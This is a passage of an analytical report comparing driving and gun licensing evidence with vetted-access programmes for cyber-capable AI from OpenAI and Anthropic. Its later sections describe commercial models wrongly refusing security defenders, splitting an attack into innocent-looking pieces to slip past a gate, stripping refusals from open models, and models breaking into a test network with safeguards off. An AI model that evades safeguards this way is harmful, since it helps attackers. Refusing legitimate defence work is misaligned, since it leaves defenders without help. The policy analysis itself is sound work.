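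Research in other states has also found no significant effect from background checks alone. One possible explanation for the earlier result was that the laws dated from the 1990s, when criminal records were far less complete. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* therefore looked at more recent laws, and also found no significant statewide reduction in gun homicide from extending checks to private sales as states currently do it.

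### Whether two states are enough

The main objection to this evidence is that it comes from very few places, where other things were changing too. The review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* found four studies that had used synthetic control on permit laws. All four relied on Connecticut, Missouri or both, so they are not four independent tests.

VerBruggen (2015), in *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?*, noted that the synthetic Connecticut behind the 40% estimate was mostly Rhode Island, where crime spiked oddly after the law passed. This is the problem with state B in the example above. The statistician Andrew Gelman also thought the estimate was too high. In *Michael LaCour in 20 years* (2015), he accepted another critic's point that Connecticut is close to New York City, where crime was falling dramatically. Some of that improvement may have spread to Connecticut,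 and a mix of other states might not capture it.

Missouri also lowered its minimum age for handgun sales in 2007, the year of the repeal (Raifman, Larson and colleagues, 2020, *State handgun purchase age minimums in the US and adolescent suicide rates*). In *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws*, suicides without guns among young adults had already risen above those in synthetic Missouri in 2006. McCourt and colleagues found that homicides without guns rose by 18.1% after the repeal, which the end of a gun permit requirement can hardly explain. If whatever caused that increase raised gun homicides by the same proportion, the repeal would account for a rise in gun homicides of about 25% (1.473 ÷ 1.181 = 1.25), roughly half the headline figure of 47.3%.

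Murphy and Morral (2026) explain in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* that, with only 50 states and relatively rare outcomes, statistically significant estimates are likely to overstate the true effect. As with driving rules, states also tend to pass several related gun laws close together, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of each.

Defenders of the findings can point out that Rudolph and colleagues found no reduction in Connecticut's non-gun homicides, though a general fall in violence spreading from New York should have reduced those too. Gun deaths also moved in opposite directions in Connecticut and Missouri after the states made opposite changes to their licensing laws, 12 years apart. A crime spike in Rhode Island in the 1990s cannot explain the change in Missouri after 2007.

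Relying on Rhode Island as a comparison could also bias the estimate downwards. Liu, Siegel and Sen (2022), in *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States*, linked permit requirements for all firearms to fewer gun deaths in nearby states, presumably because guns cross borders. If Connecticut's law also made Rhode Island safer, comparing the two would understate the benefit. But that effect would have to be large to offset the crime spike.

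The economist John Lott, a prominent opponent of gun control, objected that a law might appear to work in two states and still do harm in eight others. Gelman called this ridiculous, since a reduction in one state is no reason to expect increases in most others. Lott's hypothetical is far-fetched, but the results from other states have been less impressive than those from the first two.

The objection gives more reason to doubt the size of the estimates than their direction. Permits probably reduced gun deaths in Connecticut, but by less than the estimated 40%, and repealing them probably increased gun deaths in Missouri, but by less than the estimated 47%.

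### Other states, other measures

Maryland introduced a handgun licence in 2013, and Michigan partly repealed its licensing law in 2012. *Examining the impacts of firearm purchaser licensing laws on firearm deaths* (Kennedy, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers both states, as well as Connecticut and Missouri, and compares people aged 15 to 17, 18 to 20 and 21 to 24. In Connecticut, gun homicides and suicides fell in most of these age groups. In Missouri, gun suicides rose in all three, while the homicide results were less consistent. Results for Maryland and Michigan were mixed.

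Michigan's results are weak evidence either way, because the state removed the licence requirement only for purchases from licensed dealers, who still had to run the federal check. Maryland's results are more troubling, though Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the features of each law and its political and social context matter. Baltimore's murder rate, for example, jumped in 2015 after a man died from injuries suffered in police custody. But if local events could hide a benefit of Maryland's law, they could also have made Connecticut's law appear to work.

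The youngest group, aged 15 to 17, helps explain how a permit law might work. People that age generally cannot buy handguns legally even without such a law, so any effect on them must come through the adults and illegal sellers who supply them.

Crifasi and colleagues studied the same broad age group and found effects in the expected direction in both states, but their figures need careful reading. For Missouri's repeal, one of their methods gives almost 20 extra gun homicides per 100,000 young people and the other gives 0.58. The national rate in 2022 was only about 13 per 100,000. They seem to have converted the model's results incorrectly. The model estimates a difference in the logarithm of the rate plus one, so reversing the logarithm gives a ratio, not a number of deaths. The second estimate, 0.458 on the log scale, becomes e^0.458 − 1 = 0.58, or an increase of roughly 58%. Read the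 same way, the first estimate is a roughly twentyfold increase, which isn't credible.

Hospital records can be used to check the death statistics, because more than twice as many people survive gunshot injuries as die from them. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* used records from 2000 to 2016. Adopting a licensing law was associated with 32.3% fewer hospitalisations and Missouri's repeal with 35.7% more, while Michigan's partial repeal had no measurable effect. Only Maryland adopted such a law in those years, so the 32.3% figure describes Maryland alone. It is more favourable than the state's youth death figures, but the records cover only about three years after the law began.

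Crifasi also led a 2018 study of large urban counties, where a large share of gun homicides occur. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* cites it as evidence that permits may reduce gun homicides there. County data can reveal variation that state averages hide, but they don't add new changes in the law to study, because a permit law takes effect in every county of a state on the same day. The same limit applies to *State Gun Laws and County-Level Firearm-Related Suicide Rates* (De Sousa Lima Azevedo and Siegel, 2026), which compared counties in all 50 states from 2000 to 2023. It linked five state laws to lower suicide rates, according to *Firearm Law Combinations Linked to Fewer County Suicides* (Shaw, 2026).

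Studies of longer periods include more changes in the law. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* covers 1976 to 2022 and compares changes in homicide rates between states with and without each law. Gun homicide was 18.3% lower under permit requirements, and overall homicide was 15.4% lower. Point-of-sale checks alone made no difference, as in McCourt and colleagues' comparison. The permit estimate is less than half the original figure for Connecticut and is probably a better guide to what a typical state could expect. The study notes that homicide rates could instead be influencing which states adopt or keep permits.

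The recent national estimate for suicide is lower still. Goh and colleagues examined six kinds of gun law and state suicide rates from 1981 to 2024. Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry* reports that gun suicide rates were 7% lower in states with handgun permits, 13% lower with waiting periods and 9% lower with licences for carrying a concealed gun. States with all three had rates 25% lower. The study's design cannot show that the laws caused these differences. The figure for permits may also look small because permits and waiting periods both delay the purchase, so a model that includes both splits the effect of the delay between them. Delay matters because the risk of suicide peaked immediately after people got their first gun, according to Californian research that Crifasi and colleagues cite.

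### New York's Sullivan Act

New York's Sullivan Act of 1911 is a useful test because it was sudden and strict and long predates the disputes over Connecticut and Missouri. It followed two shootings, which wounded New York City's mayor and killed a novelist. The act required a police permit to own a handgun and made it a felony to carry a concealed one without a licence. Dealers could sell handguns only to licence holders, and owners had to tell the police before passing a gun to anyone else, a rule aimed partly at what are now called straw purchases.

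According to Depew and Swensen's *The Effect of Concealed-Carry and Handgun Restrictions on Gun-Related Deaths*, the application involved a police interview, a fee that started at 50 cents, fingerprints and four photographs. The applicant had to persuade the police that he had a good reason to want a gun, and there was no uniform standard for what counted as one. In November 1911 the police refused a doctor who had already been robbed once. Even so, the number of permits issued each year in New York City more than doubled, perhaps because the felony penalty persuaded existing owners to apply.

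Depew and Swensen compared New York with other states from 1900 to 1920, using synthetic control and a second method. Gun suicides fell by 32% to 48%. Suicides by other means did not clearly change, and there was some evidence that total suicides fell, so most people kept from guns do not seem to have killed themselves another way. The act had no clear effect on overall homicide, as predicted by one state senator, who told the bill's sponsor that a burglar could not be forced to get a licence.

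The homicide result is weaker evidence against licensing than it first appears. Death records did not separate gun homicides from others until 1910, so the researchers could not test gun homicides over the whole period, and the total for all homicides could have hidden a moderate fall. The comparison group was also small, since only ten states, including New York, were reporting deaths in 1900. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a licence will stop people who intend to break the law anyway. A robber may already have a supplier, or enough time to find one, unlike a person in a suicidal crisis.

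### Minimum ages and RAND's grades

Federal law sets 21 as the minimum age for buying a handgun from a licensed dealer and 18 for a rifle or shotgun. Some states go further, for example by applying the minimum of 21 to all guns or to private sales. An age limit is much simpler to run than a permit system.

RAND, a research organisation that reviewed American gun policy studies for a decade, grades the evidence for each law's effects as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. Its grade for minimum purchase ages has risen. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) reported limited evidence that a purchase age of 21 reduces suicides among young people, and RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reported moderate evidence. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, reports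 that the final edition gives the top grade, supportive, to the evidence that higher minimum ages reduce gun suicides among the young. The evidence for a reduction in total suicides among young adults is graded only limited. It therefore remains possible that some young people switch to other methods, or that some deaths move to a later age, as fatal crashes may have done under graduated driver licensing.

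The size of the effect is uncertain too. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated that gun suicides across all ages were 6% lower from the fifth year after a minimum-age law, with a 95% interval from 14% lower to 2% higher. Goh and colleagues included minimum ages among their six laws but did not link them to lower suicide rates. A study of young people alone should find a larger effect than one of all ages, since most people who die by gun suicide are older than 21.

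Public Health Post's *A Law for Life* describes a model that predicts 12% fewer gun suicides among young adults in states with only a minimum-age law, and 39% fewer in states with only a permit law, than in states with neither. States with both would have 33% fewer than states with only an age limit, or about 41% fewer than states with neither (0.88 × 0.67 = 0.59). Adding an age limit to an existing permit law would therefore achieve very little, though this is a model's prediction and not a test of states that made the change.

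RAND is more cautious about permits than most of the researchers who study them. Announcing the final edition, RAND (2026) cited "increased confidence" that permit laws may reduce total and firearm homicides, but it still rates the evidence for both outcomes as limited, according to Napoletano. County Health Rankings, which cites much of the same research, calls the evidence strong. The two differ largely over how much weight to give many analyses of a few changes in the law, and RAND's caution seems right for homicide.

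RAND also gives background checks a higher grade than permits. It finds moderate evidence that dealer checks reduce gun homicides and that extending checks to private sales reduces total homicides. This conflicts with the studies that found no effect from checks alone. However, the grades reflect how much good evidence there is, not the size of a law's effect. Permits could save more lives per state and still get a lower grade, because RAND has fewer studies of them. The evidence on checks is also unsettled. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated that gun homicide was 7% higher under background-check laws, with an interval from 7% lower to 23% higher.

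### Removing guns from people who already have them

A permit may have been issued years before its holder becomes dangerous. An extreme risk protection order, often called a red-flag order, lets a judge order the removal of guns from someone who has committed no crime. More than 20 US states allow these orders.

The police, or in many states a relative, ask the court for an order and present evidence of danger, such as a suicide threat. If the judge agrees, a temporary order can take effect before the owner can respond. The owner must hand over any guns and cannot legally buy others. Within a few weeks, the court holds a hearing where the owner can contest the evidence. The judge then ends the order or extends it, typically for up to a year, after which the owner gets the guns back unless the court renews the order.

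A removal order depends on someone noticing the danger and reporting it, and on someone collecting the guns. An AI developer can close an account remotely, but a gun owner keeps the gun until they surrender it or the police find it. Evidence from domestic violence cases suggests that collecting the guns matters. Napoletano reports that RAND found moderate evidence that banning people under domestic violence restraining orders from having guns reduces killings of partners, and that the evidence is stronger where the law also requires them to surrender the guns they own.

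The evidence on red-flag orders mainly concerns suicide. RAND rated this evidence inconclusive in 2020 and now rates it limited for gun suicides and total suicides. Brown, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Risk Protection Orders and Firearm and Nonfirearm Suicides in the US*, compared counties in four states that passed red-flag laws between 2018 and 2020 with counties in eight states that had none. They chose states that passed no other gun law at the same time or in the following year, which addresses one of the main objections to the permit studies. They estimated 675 fewer gun suicides, with no measurable increase in suicides by other means. Goh and colleagues, by contrast, did not link the orders to lower gun suicide rates. For homicide, *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* reports opposite results for Connecticut's and Indiana's gun seizure laws.

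Jeffrey Swanson of Duke University and his colleagues have estimated how many gun removal orders it takes to prevent one suicide. Their estimate was 10 to 20 for Connecticut, about 10 for Indiana and, in later work covering four states, 17.

Swanson's group used recorded suicides to estimate how many had been prevented, since prevented suicides can't be counted directly. They identified people whose guns the police had taken and who later killed themselves, and recorded the method. They divided the deaths from each method by the proportion of attempts that are fatal to estimate how many people had attempted suicide that way. They then estimated how many of those attempts would have involved a gun if the police had not taken it. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports that about 90% of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, compared with 53% of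 attempts by hanging. The proportion is far lower for overdoses.

Suppose courts issue 1,000 orders and ten of the people affected later die of an overdose. If 2% of overdoses are fatal, there were 500 attempts. If 60 of those would otherwise have involved a gun, about 54 of the 60 would have been fatal instead of one, so the orders averted 53 deaths, or one for every 19 orders. If only 30 would have involved a gun, the figure is one for every 38. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many people would otherwise have used a gun, which nobody can observe. It also depends on who receives the orders, because an order cannot prevent a suicide if the person was never going to attempt it.

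Court records could help test these figures against the statewide estimates. If one suicide is averted for every 17 orders, preventing the 675 deaths in Brown and colleagues' study would require about 11,500 orders in the four states. If courts issued far fewer, then either each order prevents more deaths than Swanson's group estimated, or something else reduced suicides in those states.

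## Why licensing reduces harm, and which of its causes apply to AI

Licences for drivers and gun buyers could reduce harm in five ways: keeping people out of dangerous situations, giving beginners supervised practice, excluding people who are likely to do harm, delaying someone in a crisis, and deterring misuse because the authorities know who holds a licence. Most evaluations measured the effect of a whole law, so it is unclear how much each cause contributed. Each cause depends on different conditions, and AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

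### Exposure and practice

Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway found that graduated driver licensing seems to work mostly by reducing how much teenagers drive. A rule can limit risky driving without banning all driving. The late-night trips that New South Wales banned had accounted for 3% of first-year drivers' crashes but 18% of their deaths. Moore and Morris estimate that banning these trips did about as much good as harsher rules that delay driving altogether.

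A developer can restrict the riskiest uses of AI in the same way. OpenAI refuses to run an exploit against a live web address, even for a verified professional, but this leaves most security work unaffected. Limiting total use is less effective against deliberate misuse. Driving less prevents crashes because every mile adds to the risk of an accident, but if a developer halves everyone's allowance of requests, a criminal can use the remaining half for an attack, while an honest user loses half her work. A cap would still hamper someone who wanted to attack thousands of targets. It would also limit accidents with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, by reducing the number of systems an agent can reach and damage.

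Supervised practice has a weaker record. Graduated licensing in North America lengthened the learner stage from a few weeks to six months or more, according to *Learning to Drive Safely*, yet new drivers still crash at a high rate once they drive alone. The value of professional lessons is also disputed. Much of the doubt comes from a 1983 trial in DeKalb, Georgia, but Walshe and colleagues point out that the trial predates both graduated licensing and current standards for lessons. Better skills could in principle prevent many crashes, since driver error accounts for roughly 76% to 94% of them, according to *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*.

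For AI, the closest equivalent to a learner's permit is a rule that a person must approve each action before an agent takes it. Toh and Jain rate systems on a five-level scale of autonomy, from answering prompts, through plans with human checkpoints, to acquiring resources and starting other agents. A developer could move users up a similar scale as they gain experience. That might prevent accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong database. But a user's knowledge of one model may be out of date within months, whereas a driver's skill lasts for decades.

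Practice does not make a malicious user safe, and may make him better at the attack. A probation period at least delays him, but he can spend it sending harmless requests and finish with a clean record.

### Excluding dangerous people

Two Californian studies tested exclusion directly by following people who had tried to buy a handgun. *Effectiveness of denial of handgun purchase* (1999) compared people the state had turned away because of a felony conviction with buyers who had a felony arrest. The buyers' risk of a later gun offence was 21% higher, and their risk of a violent offence was 24% higher. An arrest is weaker evidence of danger than a conviction, so one would have expected the buyers to be the safer group.

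In 1991, California began refusing handguns to people with recent convictions for violent misdemeanours. *Subsequent criminal activity among violent misdemeanants who seek to purchase handguns* (2001) made a closer comparison, following 986 people aged 21 to 34 whom the state refused that year and 787 with similar convictions who had bought handguns in the two years before. Over three years, after adjustment for age, sex and criminal history, the buyers were 1.29 times as likely to be arrested for a gun or violent crime (95% interval 1.04 to 1.60). The groups did not differ in arrests for other crimes, so a general change in crime or policing between the two periods is unlikely to explain the result.

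Refusal was associated with about 22% less risk (1 ÷ 1.29 = 0.78). This is a worthwhile reduction, but police still arrested almost a third of the refused group for some new crime within three years.

Licensing can exclude dangerous applicants only if their records predict harm. Among handgun buyers, a criminal history is strongly associated with later violence, according to *Criminal charge history, handgun purchasing, and demographic characteristics of legal handgun purchasers*. But refusing everyone with a criminal charge would have excluded nearly 17% of the Californians aged 21 to 49 who legally bought a handgun in 2001, many of whom would presumably never shoot anyone. Records are less useful to an AI developer, because few applicants have a conviction for computer crime, and a skilled intruder who has never been caught has the same clean record as an honest tester.

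Refusing someone a licence also reduces harm only if they can't easily get the same thing elsewhere. In a survey of American prisoners reported in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019), only 7% of those who had a gun during their offence had bought it from a licensed dealer in their own name. 43% had got it on the street or the underground market, and 25% from family or friends or as a gift. But these figures cover only people who got a gun, not those who failed a background check and gave up, so they can't show what share of refused buyers found another source.

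Licensing may also reduce the illegal supply of guns, because many illegal guns are first sold legally. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* cites a survey of people with experience of Baltimore's underground gun market, in which 40% said guns had become harder to find after Maryland's 2013 licensing law.

With AI, the substitutes improve every month. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. A refused applicant may only have to wait for a better open-weight model, much as some teenagers may wait until 18 to avoid graduated licensing.

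Six months can still matter a great deal. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a British government test in which models had to break into a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the later GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Denying an attacker the newest model therefore withholds a useful capability only if the attacker needs more skill than last year's model provides.

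### Delay

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied American laws that make buyers wait for a handgun, typically two to seven days. They estimated that these laws reduced gun homicides by 17%, based on changes in state waiting periods between 1970 and 2014. They got the same estimate for the 1990s alone, when a federal law imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that had not chosen one. Homicides without guns did not change significantly.

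The researchers' explanation is that anger passes, so someone who has to wait five days for a pistol may no longer want to use it. In one study they cite, domestic violence rose by 10% after an upset defeat for the local football team. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%, though this result did not hold up when the researchers allowed for each state's own trend.

The estimate that waiting periods prevent 17% of gun homicides is hard to reconcile with the prisoner survey. Alper and Glaze found that about 90% of the armed prisoners had not got their gun from a retail source, and that only one in five had got it intending to use it in the crime. A wait that affected only killers who bought their own guns from dealers could hardly prevent so many homicides. But a wait may also slow down the friends and straw buyers who supply other people, and the survey leaves out killers who then killed themselves.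 Luca and colleagues also counted some permit systems as waiting periods, although they report that the effect was not confined to those states. The true effect is probably smaller than 17%.

A short cooling-off period for new accounts would do little to stop most people who plan to misuse AI. An extortion gang that spends weeks preparing an attack can wait another five days. The delay might lead a sacked employee who wants to wreck his old firm's systems tonight to reconsider, but such people are probably a small part of the problem.

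A longer delay also gives defenders time to patch, a benefit with no close parallel in gun laws. How much they can patch depends on how many flaws there are and how many people are free to fix them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 and cites a newspaper report that emergency response teams were under strain. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now patching. But if flaws are found faster than those teams can fix them, the backlog will grow during an extra month of delay, although the delay would still postpone attacks.

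### Being identifiable

*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* found that permit laws were associated with fewer gun homicides, while point-of-sale checks alone were not. Both kinds of law exclude people with a disqualifying record, so exclusion alone probably doesn't explain the difference, even if police search records more thoroughly for permit applicants. The delay in getting a permit and buyers' reluctance to become known to the police may each explain part of it.

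Of the five causes, deterrence through identification may apply best to hosted AI. A developer can keep a record of every request, whereas a gun dealer does not see how a buyer uses a pistol. Toh and Jain would require registration for their middle tier so that an identifiable person is responsible for each use and someone can intervene if it goes wrong. They would limit anonymous users to the least capable systems.

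The record does not deter people who give a false name or live where no court will act. Investigators also have to connect the attack to the account used to prepare it. Police can trace a recovered gun by its serial number, but an exploit has none, and an attacker can rewrite the code before using it.

### How AI differs from cars and guns

A gun law can do some good even if it lets a few guns through, because a straw buyer who passes on a pistol arms only one more person and leaves the dealer with one pistol fewer. But a single leak may be enough to end the restriction on a model's secret weights, since everyone who downloads them can share further copies. Toh and Jain describe how people repeatedly retrain, merge and upload open models, which makes it harder at each step to tell where a copy came from or who is responsible for it.

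One AI user can also do far more harm than one bad driver. In the AI Security Institute's test, the models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into the network without human help. Someone who controlled such a model could run many copies against many networks at once. A licensing regime might therefore prevent hundreds of small frauds and still fail badly because it missed one attack on a power grid.

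A driving licence belongs to one person, who can be tested, fined and banned, but an AI account may belong to a company with hundreds of staff. Suppose each of 500 employees has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance in a year of misusing the account or losing a password to a thief. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%, even if the company is honest. The user may also be an automated agent, which has no licence that can be revoked and can start other agents. Somebody has to be responsible for what the agent does, and checking the person who opened the account does little to predict how the agent will behave a month later.

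Finally, no count of AI harms is comparable to the count of crash deaths. Police and doctors record road deaths whatever the licensing law. Many companies never report a break-in, and investigators often cannot tell whether the intruder used a model, let alone which one. The number of published vulnerabilities is a poor substitute, because defenders find many of them. Cryptocurrency thefts are easier to see, but Lambert notes that the industry already had a long history of hacks. Developers also tend to release a model in many countries on the same day, which leaves no unaffected state from which to build a synthetic control.

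### A simple model of a gate

Without that count, a calculation can at least show which quantities matter. Suppose a gate stands between applicants and a dangerous capability. Let m be the share of malicious applicants who pass, and s the share of those refused who find an equivalent elsewhere. A malicious applicant does no harm only if the gate stops him and he then fails to find a substitute, so:

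share of misuse prevented = (1 − m)(1 − s)

In an invented example, a service has a million users, 100 of them malicious. The gate stops 90 of the malicious users (m = 0.1), and 45 of those find a substitute (s = 0.5), so it prevents 45% of the misuse. It also wrongly refuses 2% of the 999,900 legitimate users, which is 19,998 people, or about 222 for every malicious user it stops.

The high number of wrongful refusals comes from the rarity of malicious users. If p is the malicious share of the people at the gate and f the rate of wrongful refusal, then:

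legitimate refusals per malicious refusal = f(1 − p) ÷ [p(1 − m)]

The developer can raise p by checking fewer people. Suppose only 10,000 users ever ask for the restricted capability, and all 100 malicious users are among them. Checking only those 10,000 stops the same 90 malicious users but refuses just 198 legitimate ones (2% of 9,900), or 2.2 for every malicious user stopped. The other 990,000 users are never checked.

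The table starts from this narrower gate. Each later row changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Misuse prevented | Legitimate refusals per malicious refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gate for the 10,000 who ask | 45% | 2.2 |
| Gate stops 99% of malicious applicants | 49.5% | 2.0 |
| 10% of those stopped find a substitute | 81% | 2.2 |
| 90% of those stopped find a substitute | 9% | 2.2 |
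| 40 of the 100 malicious users never ask | 27% | 3.7 |
| Gate wrongly refuses 20% of legitimate applicants | 45% | 22 |

Even perfect vetting could prevent only 50% of the misuse if half of the people it stops use substitutes instead. Making substitutes scarce helps much more than improving vetting, but a developer has little control over what its competitors release.

The narrower gate works only if malicious users have to go through it. Someone might get the same result from the ordinary model by splitting an attack into innocent-looking pieces. If 40 of the 100 do this, the share prevented falls to 27%.

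The formula also treats all malicious users alike. The most skilled are probably the most likely both to pass and to find a substitute if refused. Suppose one professional would do as much harm as the other 99 malicious users together, and has an 80% chance of passing and a 90% chance of finding a substitute if refused. The gate would prevent an expected 2% of that person's harm (0.2 × 0.1). It would still stop about 45% of malicious users, but prevent only 23.5% of the total harm.

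The model also fails when access can be copied, because it assumes that each applicant acts alone. If any of the 100 applicants who passed could supply all the others, the gate would work only if it stopped all 100. If each has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A developer who hands out copies of the weights is in roughly this position. With hosted access, a person who passes can still run requests for others, but the developer may notice the traffic and close the account.

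Deterrence works in the opposite direction, because some people may never apply if they have to give their names. This adds most where vetting is poor. Suppose 20 of the 100 stay away for that reason and half of those find a substitute. Prevention rises only from 45% to 46%, since the gate would have stopped most of them anyway. If the gate stopped only 30% of malicious applicants, the same deterrence would raise prevention from 15% to 22%.

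The formula leaves out the harm of wrongly refusing defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported that commercial models blocked its staff when they tried to analyse material from a security incident, so they ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) uses the case to explain what it calls the asymmetry problem: an incident responder and an attacker may submit identical attack code, and a filter that examines only the code cannot tell them apart. In the example, that would push the rate of wrongful refusal among security workers well above 2%.

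The narrower gate prevents 45 misuses and refuses 198 legitimate users. It does more good than harm only if the average misuse would do more than 4.4 times as much harm as the average wrongful refusal. For the gate in front of all million users, the ratio is 444. If half of the refused defenders find a substitute, as Hugging Face did, the ratio for the narrower gate falls to 2.2. However, a defender who switches to an open model loses the first developer's filters and updates. Reliable information about who is asking would reduce wrongful refusals.

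## Programmes that unlock restricted AI capabilities for vetted users

OpenAI and Anthropic gather such information by asking security professionals to apply for access. Both companies block much cybersecurity work for the public but relax the blocks for applicants they have vetted. OpenAI opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and now runs it as part of Daybreak. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, for organisations that maintain the most critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program, for other security teams. It combined the two in October.

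### What everyone is refused

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes two default safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that could work alone for hours or days. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and automated monitors look for suspicious activity. A request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a user who wants to fix them or one who wants to exploit them, and neither safeguard can distinguish the two from the request alone. OpenAI accepted that the safeguards might get in the way of honest developers while the company adjusted its safeguards.

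Anthropic's public models have filters that block most cyber work, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone can still use the models to review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts. The filters may stop users from testing whether an exploit works, even on systems they own.

Some work stays off limits after approval. Anthropic's current rules, set out in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), prohibit mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent at every tier. In May 2026, OpenAI was still blocking verified users from exploiting other people's systems and from stealth and persistence, the techniques intruders use to hide in a network and stay there.

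### Application and review

In February, individuals could get Trusted Access by passing an automated identity check, while teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join a smaller, invitation-only group. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers for users willing to give further proof that they were defenders. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) aimed to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wanted to use objective criteria and automate the checks over time, so that its staff would not decide arbitrarily whose work was legitimate.

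Anthropic requires individual applicants to show a government photo ID and organisations to give their legal name, address and registration number. Both must describe their security work. The programme has had three tiers since October, all with access to the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
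| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Main security requirements | Multi-factor login | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |

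Applicants for Red Team Access must show that they already do this kind of work. A penetration-testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent CVE credit (public acknowledgement for finding a catalogued software flaw). A smaller firm without such evidence must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services and employ at least two certified testers. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

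These documents mostly prove competence and an established business. Skilled applicants can still have bad intentions, but running a plausible company for a year costs money and leaves records, which would probably deter an opportunist, though not an intelligence service that already has front companies. Defense Access is easier to get, and its two-day target leaves little time to investigate anything beyond the applicant's identity and stated work.

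Certification does not resolve every concern about an organisation. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious with companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, although government red teams may apply. OpenAI has taken on NATO as a direct customer. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* (November 2026) describes giving the alliance's core institutions access to advanced cyber models.

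Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without needing new approval for current models. Applicants who don't qualify for the tier they want can use a lower one while the review continues. Rejected applicants can reapply after a week. By December, Red Team reviews were taking more than two weeks because so many firms had applied.

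### Two ways to lift a restriction

After approving a user, a developer can relax the blocking classifiers on its standard model for that user or provide a separate model trained to be more permissive.

Vetted users send requests to the same model as other users, but a permission on their account lets through requests that the classifiers would otherwise block. In Anthropic's programme, a company's administrator attaches this permission to a role or to a workspace, a separate area within the company's account. The company's penetration testers can then write exploits while its accountants keep the public settings. Anthropic can remove the permission without taking away access to the ordinary model.

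In April, OpenAI introduced a separate model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. It trained this version of GPT-5.4 to refuse legitimate security work less often and to reverse-engineer compiled programs, which means working out what they do without their source code. Variants of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 followed.

Daybreak has offered both forms since August, as OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, and Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal filters and only 2.0% without them. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

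Removing the filters made so little difference because the model's own training still led it to refuse. But OpenAI chose unusually sensitive requests for this test, so Blue may help much more with everyday defence, where the filters could be the main obstacle.

At 95%, the model does almost everything an approved user asks, so it gives little protection against an approved user with bad intentions. The programme therefore depends on vetting and monitoring.

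Training a separate model does not improve every skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but it did worse on an open-ended test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter, less detailed reports. The developer also has to repeat the training for each new generation, whereas a permission on an account can carry over to the next model. Someone who stole the permissive model would not have to remove its refusals, but this adds only a modest risk because researchers have stripped refusals from open models cheaply.

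OpenAI acknowledges that a model with fewer safeguards may cause harm through misalignment (acting against its user's intentions) as well as misuse. It therefore encourages Daybreak customers to turn on automatic review of its coding agent's risky actions. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November, introduces a model that OpenAI trained to stay within the scope researchers set.

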